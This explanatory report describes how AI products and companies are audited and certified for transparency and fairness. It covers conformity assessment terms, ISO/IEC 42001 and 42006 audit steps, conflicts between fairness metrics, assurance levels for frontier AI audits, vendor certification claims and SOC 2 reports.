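# How AI products are audited and certified for transparency and fairness

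## What it means to certify an AI product

Certification of an AI product is a formal statement by an independent body that the product, or the company behind it, meets stated requirements. Hospitals, banks and employers look for certification because they can seldom examine a vendor's system themselves. The requirements may cover security or accuracy, but buyers and regulators also ask about transparency (whether people can learn that they are dealing with an AI system, and how it works) and fairness (whether the system treats groups of people alike).

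Certifying AI products belongs to an older field, conformity assessment, which developed its vocabulary around manufactured goods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain that vocabulary. Their standard *Conformity assessment* (2020), usually cited as ISO/IEC 17000, defines the activity as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, whether detailed or general. A requirement as general as "The system shall be fair" therefore qualifies, although two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same AI product meets it. ISO does not certify companies itself, so they have to go to an outside certification body, as ISO's web page *Conformity assessment* explains.

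### Who checks, and what they issue

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If the company checks the software for bias itself, or hires a consultant who works under its control, the check is a first-party assessment. If an employer checks the software before buying it, the check is a second-party assessment, because the employer has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC also put regulators and consumer groups in this category because they represent users, though most people would not use the term that way. A third-party assessor is independent of the vendor and has no interest as a user.

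An auditor's independence matters mostly for credibility. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders seldom trust internal audits, partly because companies run them differently and partly because they rarely share the results. But a third-party auditor may still depend on the vendor for its fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

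The remaining terms describe either how an assessor finds something out or what the assessor issues afterwards.

| Term | Meaning | Example: the applicant-ranking software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Measuring a characteristic by a set procedure | A laboratory runs 5,000 past applications through the software and reports how many women and men reach the top tenth |
| Inspection | Examining an object and judging whether it conforms, sometimes on professional judgement | An inspector opens the installed software and checks that applicants see the required notice |
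| Audit | Gathering information and evaluating it objectively against requirements fixed in advance | An auditor reads the company's records of bias tests and interviews the staff who ran them |
| Attestation | Issuing a statement, after a decision, that the object meets the requirements | Any of the three statements below |
| Declaration | First-party attestation | The vendor signs its own statement |
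| Certification | Third-party attestation about anything except an assessor's competence | A certification body issues a certificate |
| Accreditation | Third-party attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent | An accreditation body approves the certification body for this kind of work |

In this vocabulary, certification is one kind of attestation. Accountants use "attestation" differently. Their attestation report is a written opinion on whether a company's description of itself and its controls (the measures it operates to meet a criterion) satisfy stated criteria. SOC 2 reports, which software vendors often show to customers, are of this type and are not certificates. ISO/IEC specify that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

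Accreditation is the assessment of certification bodies. ISO's *Competency or management system based standards?* (2016) describes a hierarchy in which accreditation bodies, which national governments usually appoint or recognise, assess certification bodies, which in turn assess companies. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another so that a certificate issued in one country will be recognised in others. On 1 January 2026, one organisation took over the international role that two bodies had shared, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures' *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. A certification body can operate without accreditation unless a regulator or customer requires it, and its accreditation may cover only part of its work. Accreditation bodies publish the scope they have granted, so a buyer can check whether it includes the standard named on a vendor's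 certificate.

### The company, the product and the test result

A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines by which an organisation governs an activity. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks, kept records and corrected its mistakes. ISO states that the resulting certificate covers the management system and "not the organization or its products and services themselves". The main standard of this kind for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that such a certificate shows that a company has a documented and audited process for treating AI risks, but not whether any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which concerns AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, agrees, and therefore adds a separate diagnosis of the machine to the audit result.

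Product certification starts with a named product and the requirements that apply to it. The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, gives examples of such requirements under six headings, including fairness and transparency. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the catalogue's detailed criteria for an individual system with the organisational focus of ISO/IEC 42001.

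A test result is narrower than a certification. The US National Academies distinguish independent testing, which a laboratory performs as a service to a manufacturer, from certification, in which an unbiased third party verifies through testing and other means that the product conforms. For example, a laboratory might find that a speech recogniser gets 92% of men's words right and 88% of women's. To certify the product, someone must also decide whether that four-point gap is acceptable.

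ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015) sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 (2012) does so for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Both require competence, consistency and impartiality. ISO is revising the product standard. The German standards institute, DIN, published the final draft, *Conformity assessment* (2026), in August 2026 and took comments until 28 October. A buyer who is unsure what a vendor's certificate covers can learn a lot by asking which standard the certification body followed.

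One kind of evidence is a poor guide to the others. A company can follow its bias-review procedure, record a large gap between groups, accept the gap as a tolerable risk and ship the product, and its management system may still conform to the standard. Conversely, a carefully tested product can come from a company that never repeats the test after an update. Brundage and colleagues describe several mistaken inferences of this kind, which they call abstraction errors. One is "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the best-behaved product and readers take the finding as typical of the company. Another is "configuration drift", in which the underlying model stays the same but its behaviour changes because someone has altered its instructions, filters, data sources or access to tools. They also point out that safe components can make an unsafe system. Their subject is safety and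 security, but fairness has the same problem. A ranking model that treats men and women alike may stop doing so once an employer adds a filter for employment gaps.

### From a principle to a decision

A principle such as fairness has to be made specific before a product can be certified against it. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, describe five increasingly specific layers: law, standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification. If a layer is missing, assessors use their own judgement instead.

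A simple transparency principle shows what the narrowing involves. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI wrote that "humans need to be aware that they are interacting with an AI system" (quoted by Verma and colleagues). A certification body might have to apply this principle to a bank's chat assistant.

Certification needs a criterion, meaning a requirement specific enough for an assessor to decide whether the evidence meets it. For example, a criterion might require the assistant to display a notice before its first answer, in the language of the conversation, saying that the user is talking to an AI system, and never to claim to be human when a user asks. This rules out practices that the principle left open, such as disclosing the AI only in the terms of service or showing an English notice in a Spanish conversation.

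The certification body then specifies the evidence it needs, which might include the design specification, the wording of the notice in every language, screenshots from the website and the phone app, the bank's standing instructions to the model, and a log of changes since the last release. These documents show what the bank intended, so the assessor also tests what the assistant does. The assessor opens 200 new conversations across all channels and languages, and at some point in each asks whether there is a person on the other end. The product passes if the notice appears in all 200 conversations and the assistant never claims to be human. A single failure is a nonconformity, which the bank must correct before it can receive the certificate.

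Even a clean result can't rule out a low failure rate. If the assistant fails in 1.5% of conversations, the chance that 200 independent conversations reveal no failure is 0.985 to the power of 200, or about 5%. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1.5%, but little evidence that it is much lower. At a million conversations a year, a 1.5% failure rate would mean 15,000 failures. A stricter scheme would need to test more conversations or continually check the bank's logs.

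The criterion also covers only one part of transparency. A customer who knows that the assistant is an AI system may still not know why it refused a request for a larger overdraft. Verma and colleagues distinguish three properties that people often confuse. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. Explainability means making the system's workings understandable to people. Auditability means that the system can be independently evaluated against set standards, even if it isn't open to the public. A certificate with "transparency" in its title could be based on any of these, so its criteria are a better guide than its title to what was assessed.

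### Why fairness is harder

Most people would accept some version of the notice criterion, but there is no such obvious starting point for fairness. A group fairness metric is a number that compares a system's results across groups, and several are in common use. Selection-rate parity requires the system to select the same share of each group. Equal error rates require it to wrongly reject the same share of qualified people in every group and wrongly accept the same share of unqualified people in every group.

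Equal selection rates and equal error rates both sound reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from group A are qualified, and 30 of 100 from group B. A perfect ranking tool selects exactly the qualified people, so its error rates are zero in both groups, but it selects 60% of A and 30% of B. Selecting 45% of each group would make the error rates unequal, because the tool would have to reject 15 of the 60 qualified applicants from A and accept 15 of the 70 unqualified applicants from B.

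A better algorithm would not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the qualified share of a group, *t* the share of its qualified members the tool selects, and *f* the share of its unqualified members the tool selects. The group's selection rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*), or *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*. Equal error rates mean that *t* and *f* are the same for both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, their selection rates can then match only when *t* equals *f*, which makes the tool useless because it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

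One such dispute arose over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica audited it and found systemic bias against defendants of colour, as Verma and colleagues recount. ProPublica had compared error rates. The developer replied with a different metric, saying that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. A certification scheme that required only "a fairness test" would not have settled the dispute, because it would not have specified which metric to use.

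Someone therefore has to choose the metric, the groups to compare, the evidence of who is "qualified", and the threshold for passing. The choice of groups matters because a tool can treat women and men alike, and Black and white applicants alike, and still do badly by Black women. If past hiring decisions determine who counts as qualified, any prejudice in those decisions passes into the error rates, and the tool may look fair because it reproduces those decisions accurately. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group (30/60, or 0.5, in the example above), but someone still has to decide whether a ratio of 0.8 is good enough. Small groups also make the results noisier. If a tool selects half of a large population, its selection rate in a random sample of 20 people will often be 40% or 60%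 by chance.

Agarwal and Nene observe that laws may require a fairness assessment without specifying the methods, benchmarks or tools, so different assessors evaluate systems inconsistently. Leaving the choice of metric open probably creates a worse problem than inconsistency, because a vendor can compute several metrics and submit the one on which its product does best.

### What the assessor gets to see

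An assessor's access limits what they can conclude. Documents show what a company has decided and recorded, and interviews help show whether staff work that way. Querying the running system, often called black-box access, shows how it behaves on the inputs the assessor chose to try. Data from training, testing or real use let the assessor recompute the vendor's figures. For fairness, this usually requires knowing which group each person belongs to, which many vendors do not record. Access to model internals lets the assessor examine the model's learned numerical weights and its internal activity as it runs. Auditors call partial access to these internals grey-box access and full access white-box access.

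Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on the connection between access and confidence. Each level builds on the access provided at the level below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal information; the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
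| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; some training data; decision records; interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion |
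| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice, though they concede that some other fields would not count it as an audit. They expected AAL-2 to become workable by mid-2026 and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

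The scale is a proposal, and some of its authors work for organisations that carry out assessments, such as METR and UL Solutions. It covers safety and security at a small number of very large developers, so it should not be used unchanged to interpret a certificate for a hiring tool. More access to a model's internals is not always more useful for assessing fairness. An assessor with a year of real hiring outcomes and reliable group labels would probably learn more about bias than one who had only the model's weights. Fairness assessments can still adopt the scale's practice of stating, next to each conclusion, what the assessor saw and what the assessor took on trust.

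Auditors also see a product only as it was at the time of the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. In an older arrangement, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, the certification body repeats some of its checks at intervals and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product or company no longer conforms. Between checks, it normally learns of a change only if the vendor reports it.

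## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can ask a certification body to audit it against these requirements. ISO and IEC published the standard, the first international one for AI management systems, in December 2023. According to ISO (2023), it offers a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". India has adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024).

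Anyone who has been through an ISO/IEC 27001 audit will recognise most of ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard for managing information security, and many software vendors are already certified to it. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, calls the two standards siblings, though people often describe the AI standard as an offshoot. Both follow the template ISO uses for all its management-system standards, so they share clause numbers and much of their wording.

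ISO/IEC 42001 differs from ISO/IEC 27001 mainly in the risks it covers. A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 protects information with controls such as encryption and login restrictions. According to *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), the AI standard adds controls for data governance, transparency, bias and human oversight. The company must also assess how its AI systems could affect people outside the company. If it is already certified to ISO/IEC 27001, it can reuse its internal audits and incident procedures, and one combined audit can cover both standards. Sigman works for Schellman, a firm that sells these audits.

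### What the standard requires

The mandatory requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. The examples below are for a vendor of applicant-ranking software.

| Clause | What the company must do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4. Context | Identify its role, the people with an interest in its AI, and the boundaries of the management system | A scope document that includes the ranking product and leaves out an experimental chatbot |
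| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A named manager who reports to the board on the management system |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, plan how to assess and treat risks, define an impact assessment process, set objectives | A risk register with an entry for ranking women too low |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Training records for the engineers who run bias tests |
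| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at set intervals or when significant changes come up | A new impact assessment before the product starts scoring video interviews |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and hold management reviews | An internal audit report and the minutes of the meeting that discussed it |
| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities and deal with their causes | A record of why one release skipped its bias test, and what changed afterwards |

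Clause 6 matters most for fairness. The company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, compares each risk with them and chooses controls. Management then approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. The company must also carry out an impact assessment of how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and take the results into account when it assesses risks.

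Annex A lists 38 controls in nine areas, including impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data and suppliers. It allows a company to leave controls out, replace them or add its own, so Sigman overstates the requirement by describing compliance with all 38 as a condition of certification. The company records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For instance, a vendor that buys a finished model might exclude the control on development data. If the auditor learned that the vendor was fine-tuning the model on customers' hiring records, the exclusion would no longer be justified.

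Annex B contains most of the practical detail and gives guidance on every control. A company can implement a control in its own way and does not have to explain in the statement of applicability which guidance it ignored. Two vendors can therefore both list "verification and validation" as applied even if one tests results by sex and race and the other measures only overall accuracy.

A buyer can learn more from the statement of applicability than from the certificate, but may have trouble getting it. *SECure* (2020), a proposal for a social and environmental certificate for AI, argued that companies display certification marks widely while these statements are hard to obtain, and proposed building the statement into the certificate. The rules for AI certifiers now partly address this by requiring a certificate to identify the version of the statement it is based on, so the buyer at least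 knows which document to ask for.

### The audit, step by step

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules specific to AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, prints the two sets of rules side by side in its April 2026 checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

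The company first proposes a scope, and the certification body has to check that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The certification body also asks whether any records, source code or raw data are off limits. If it can't audit the management system properly without them, the audit has to wait until the company grants access.

The company's internal auditors also check whether the management system meets the standard and the company's own rules, and top management reviews the results. The external auditor later reads the internal audit reports and, if the company is large and fast-moving, may ask more questions about a report that found no problems than about one that listed several.

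Stage 1 covers documents and design. The auditor reads the scope, policies, risk and impact assessment methods, and statement of applicability, and warns the company about anything that could become a nonconformity. Tamura (2025), who also works for Schellman, says in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* that this stage takes one or two days, and that Stage 2 usually follows after 4 to 12 weeks and should start within six months.

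In Stage 2, the auditor checks whether the company does what its documents describe. Tamura says this takes three to nine days or more, and Sigman says one to three weeks. Auditors interview staff, watch them work and sample records. For the ranking software, an auditor might choose six of the past year's 40 releases and ask to see the bias-test report and sign-off for each.

Sampling can easily miss problems. If four of those 40 releases had skipped the bias test, a random sample of six would contain none of the four about half the time. The audit report must carry a disclaimer that auditing relies on samples. The auditing rules require interviews, observation and document review, but they don't require anyone to run the product. An auditor may add other methods, but a buyer can't assume that the auditor tested the ranking software on even one applicant.

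An auditor who finds a nonconformity must cite the specific requirement and the evidence, but may not suggest a solution. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One skipped bias test would probably be minor, while having no procedure for bias testing would probably be major if the company had named bias as a serious risk. The certification body must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity before it issues a certificate. For a minor one, it only has to accept the company's plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still have known problems to fix. If the body can't verify a major correction within six months of the end of Stage 2, it has to repeat that stage.

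Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year and a full recertification audit before it expires. A surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit, according to Tamura, and often covers only a sample of the controls. The certification body can also audit at short notice after a complaint, and it must suspend the certificate if the management system fails seriously or persistently. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced accredited certification for four AI services (Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe) in November 2024, and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

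### Who may audit

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 and applies to certification bodies, not to the companies they certify (ISO, 2025). Certificates issued before that month, including AWS's first, predate these rules.

Its strictest provision bars a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on risk management or on management systems for AI, information security or data protection, because the body could end up auditing its own advice. It also may not recommend specific solutions or carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". Under the general rules, a body that has performed a company's internal audits should wait at least two years before certifying the system it audited. A certification body may teach a public course if the content is generic.

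The boundary is hard to keep in practice. Tamura recommends an optional readiness assessment, in which a reviewer finds gaps for the company to close before the formal audit. A certification body can offer this to its own client only to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. It cannot run a trial audit, advise on how to close the gaps or use the assessment to shorten the real audit.

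ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum qualifications. Each auditor needs:

- a university education or equivalent professional training
- at least four years' hands-on work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work on AI
- at least 24 hours of training in auditing AI management systems
- recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits

The team as a whole must understand impact assessment, data quality, bias and the algorithms involved. During a transition period that runs into 2027, team leaders may count ISO/IEC 27001 audits in place of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, so some will have learned the job mainly by auditing information security. An auditor with one year of AI work can probably check that a bias test took place, but may not notice if the company chose a metric that hides bias.

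These rules bind a certifier only if an accreditation body enforces them. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before ISO and IEC had published the final draft. To accredit a certifier, by contrast, the body reviews its procedures and watches it conduct an audit. *LAAF* dates the start of accredited certification to 2024–2025 and describes the evidence on adoption as thin. There is still little record by which to judge how well these audits work.

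### The evidence on transparency and fairness

Four groups of controls relate most directly to transparency and fairness. The evidence in the last column comes largely from Annex B, so a careful auditor could ask for it, but a company may have good reasons to offer something else.

| Controls | Requirement | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact assessment (A.5) | Assess and document effects on individuals, groups and society throughout the life cycle | The procedure, including who performs the assessment and when; completed assessments covering intended use, misuse, predictable failures and relevant demographic groups; advice from outside experts |
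| Data quality (A.7.4, with A.4.3 and A.7.3) | Define data requirements and ensure that the data meet them | Records of sources and labelling; demographics of the people in the data; known biases; a comparison of the training data with the people the product will judge; corrections to the data or model |
| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Define tests and criteria for using them | The test plan; the reasons for choosing the test data; acceptable error rates; results for each release; decisions on releases that missed a target |
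| Information for users (A.8.2) | Determine what information users need, and provide it | Notices that an AI system is in use; instructions for overriding it; accuracy figures, including any differences between groups; the company's criteria for what to disclose; checks that the information is current and easy to find |

Other controls help catch problems after release. The company has to monitor its systems and keep event logs while the systems are in use. It also has to give outsiders a way to report adverse effects, and Annex B mentions unfairness as an example.

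For products like the ranking software, the control on information for users covers recruiters but not applicants, whom the standard calls AI subjects. A separate control, A.8.5, only requires the company to work out what it is obliged to tell other interested parties, including applicants. A vendor could therefore give recruiters an excellent manual and tell rejected applicants nothing, unless a law, a contract or its own policy required more.

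### How an unequal product can pass

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no fairness metric and sets no limit on the gap between groups. Agarwal and Nene observe that it does not directly address fairness, though it gives companies a framework for dealing with bias. The guidance on development objectives starts from the case where an organisation has chosen fairness as an objective. Under the guidance on data quality, the company adjusts its data and model until fairness is "acceptable for the use case", and the company decides what is acceptable.

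Annex B names one performance metric as an example, the F1 score, which accounts for both wrong selections and wrong rejections. If a tool selects *TP* qualified applicants and *FP* unqualified ones, and rejects *FN* qualified ones, then F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*). A perfect tool scores 1, and the company decides what score its system has to reach.

Suppose the vendor requires an overall F1 score of at least 0.80 before release, and tests the software on 1,000 past applicants.

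| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Qualified and selected (*TP*) | 360 | 60 | 420 |
| Unqualified and selected (*FP*) | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Qualified and rejected (*FN*) | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| F1 score | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The software passes with 0.85, although it rejects 40% of the qualified applicants in group B and only 10% of those in group A. Suppose the vendor records the gap in its impact assessment, management accepts the remaining risk under the company's criteria, and the manual tells customers about it. An auditor could conclude that all of this meets the standard and recommend certification.

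The same gap would lead to a nonconformity if the vendor had broken its own rules, for example by setting a limit of ten percentage points between groups and then releasing the software without addressing the breach. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors determine whether a company has achieved the objectives of its AI management system, so a company with a demanding fairness target runs a greater risk of a finding than one with a vague target. ISO/IEC 42001 does little to prevent vague targets, because it requires objectives to be measurable only "if practicable".

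The law does limit the company's freedom. Its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and a company that ignored discrimination law would have trouble showing that it had met them. But ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes a note that a management-system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. The auditor looks at how the company keeps track of its legal duties and does not rule on whether a 30-point gap is unlawful.

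### Reading a vendor's scope

Workday, which sells human resources and finance software, announced in a June 2025 press release that Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001 (Workday, 2025). In the release, the leader of Schellman's ISO practice calls Schellman Workday's "trusted partner", which is an odd description because a certifier's value to the public lies in its independence.

Workday's compliance page lists the products its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers, including Human Capital Management, Talent Management, Payroll and Workforce Management. HiredScore, the company's AI product for recruiting, is not on that list. The same page lists HiredScore under ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, so a buyer who skims the row of badges could easily assume that all of them apply to it. The omission is not evidence that HiredScore is biased or badly managed, since Workday may not have brought it into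 its AI management system yet. But someone buying HiredScore to screen applicants should ask Workday whether the certificate covers it before giving the certificate any weight.

For the listed products, the certificate means an outside auditor found that Workday's way of managing AI met the standard. The certificate doesn't contain a bias result for any of them. The list also leaves out Workday's role for each product and the version of the statement of applicability, so a buyer would need to open the certificate for those details.

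ServiceNow, a business software company, gives some of these details in a footnote to its announcement. The certification covers the management system that supports ServiceNow AI, with the company acting as AI producer and AI provider, under a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025. ServiceNow's use of another vendor's AI to hire its own staff would presumably fall outside that scope. In the main text, ServiceNow states that the certification "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards". Readers could take this as a claim about the products, which the footnote does not support. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, named no products in its certification announcement and put the certificate on a separate site.

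ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified companies from implying that the certification body has certified a product. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A certificate may still help a vendor in court. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats it as evidence of due care in a negligence claim, although its legal effect under the EU AI Act is limited because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised European standard.

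### Process or outcome

Critics object that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies only a process. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for a new independent certification, accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 and similar schemes provide a usable baseline for governance, but objects that a company can meet every requirement and still sell a product that brings no measurable benefit to anyone. The paper focuses mainly on benefits to communities, but its argument is stronger for fairness, because benefit is hard to define for products in general, while a vendor with suitable data can calculate the selection rates of two groups in an afternoon.

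Defenders of process certification reply that products change too fast for product certification to keep up. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) argues that an AI system's behaviour shifts as developers add data, fine-tune it and put it to new uses, so a one-time certification soon goes out of date. Ordinary software has a similar problem. *SoK* (2026) examines Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, and finds that an evaluation can take months while the vendor releases new versions weekly or even daily. The version that was tested may no longer be in use when the certificate is issued, and customers of cloud software can't choose to stay on it.

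The reply is a good argument against relying on a single product test, but a weaker defence of ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands, because a process standard could include a rule about outcomes. For example, it could require vendors of hiring software to measure selection rates by group before every release, block any release in which the gap between groups exceeds a stated limit, and let the auditor rerun the test on a few recent versions. *SoK* raises a similar possibility for security, in which evaluators certify the process that produces new versions and spot-check some of them, but concludes that no scheme has a workable form of this yet. For fairness, someone would also have to set the limit, and ISO would struggle to choose one that suited hiring, medicine and lending in every country.

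The existing standard addresses change to some extent. Companies must repeat their assessments when significant changes come up, and Annex B covers systems whose performance drifts because the data they encounter have changed. But the certification body may learn of a change late. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certified company to report without delay anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard, such as a new owner, the loss of key staff or a major change to its processes. These examples don't include replacing the model inside a product, so a vendor could reasonably conclude that it didn't need to report a replacement until the next surveillance audit.

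Brundage and colleagues, writing about the most capable AI systems, want each certification to specify the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it depends on, and the changes that would require a new evaluation. They call for continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest. They acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change in a system's capabilities should trigger recertification.

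## SOC 2 reports, Germany's AI criteria and the Delve allegations

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows a buyer that a company passed its audit, but not what the auditor tested. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report is far longer. It describes the company's system, lists the controls the auditor examined, and gives the test and result for each. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, and only a licensed accounting firm may sign a report.

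Large businesses often ask for a recent SOC 2 report before they sign a contract, so US software companies that sell to them can hardly avoid it. The reports mainly cover security, but some buyers treat them as proof that a vendor is trustworthy in general. Auditors can use the same method with other criteria, and Germany has tried it on AI.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

The company being examined writes much of the report itself. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an investigation by anonymous customers of a firm that sells compliance software, sets out the usual five sections and who should write each. The examples are again for a vendor of applicant-ranking software.

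| Section | Author | Contents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Auditor's report | Auditor | Scope, the auditor's duties and the opinion | The controls met the security criteria from January to June |
| 2. Management's assertion | Company | A signed statement that the report's account of the company is accurate | One page with the chief executive's signature |
| 3. System description | Company | The product, the technology and people behind it, and the security measures | Where the software stores applicants' CVs and who can open them |
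| 4. Controls, tests and results | Company lists the controls; auditor writes the tests and results | One entry for each control | "A second engineer approves every release", followed by what the auditor checked and found |
| 5. Other information | Company | Anything else the company wants readers to know | Why two releases went out without approval |

This division of labour protects the report's readers. The company writes the description because it knows its own system best, but the auditor has to decide what to test and what the evidence shows. If an auditor only signed results that someone else had drafted, readers would have no independent check on the company's claims.

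### From tests to an opinion

Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* gives the usual distinction between the two types of SOC 2 report. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively. Type I therefore applies to a single date and Type II to a period, often between three months and a year.

Suppose the vendor ships 120 releases between January and June. For a Type I report dated 30 June, the auditor reads the approval rule, looks at how the release software enforces it, and perhaps follows one release from start to finish. For a Type II report, the auditor might pick 25 of the 120 and check each for the second engineer's approval. Auditors also use interviews and observation, as in ISO audits, and sometimes repeat a step themselves to see if they get the same result.

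If two of the 25 releases have no approval, the auditor records an exception in section 4. The auditor then considers whether the company's other controls still meet the criterion, for instance because an automatic check would have blocked a faulty release anyway. If they do, the opinion can still be unqualified, which is the clean result that vendors want. A buyer who looks only for the word "unqualified" can therefore miss the two unapproved releases. A qualified opinion means that the company fell short on something specific, and an adverse opinion means that the problems are widespread. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

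Some controls operate only after a particular event. For example, a company may promise to delete a customer's data when the customer leaves. If no customer leaves during the audit period, the control does not operate and the auditor cannot test it. The report should record both facts.

### Why fairness hardly comes up

The AICPA's Trust Services Criteria cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides which of the other four to add. Many of the security criteria come from COSO, an internal control framework that accountants use mostly for financial reporting. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* suggests fitting AI risks into this existing structure.

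Processing integrity, the category closest to fairness, concerns whether the system processes data completely, accurately, on time and in a way that meets the company's objectives. A ranking tool that scores every application promptly and by the same method could satisfy these criteria and still rank women below equally qualified men, unless the company had set an objective that ruled this out. Privacy covers how the company collects, uses and deletes applicants' personal data, but not the model's inferences from that data.

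Explainability gets little attention for a similar reason. The system description shows customers who runs the servers and who can access them, but it doesn't have to explain why one applicant ranked above another. Vendors also usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence, so applicants are unlikely to see one.

As with ISO/IEC 42001, a vendor can bring fairness into a SOC 2 audit by setting itself a rule on it. If the vendor promises customers that it compares selection rates by sex before each release, the auditor can test whether it did so, but need not judge whether the gap was acceptable. The accounting firm KPMG lists bias and explainability among the AI risks to consider in SOC reports.

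The AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria in October 2026. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, the risks of automated decisions, and attacks such as prompt manipulation. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027. It has also proposed changes to the rules for the system description, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

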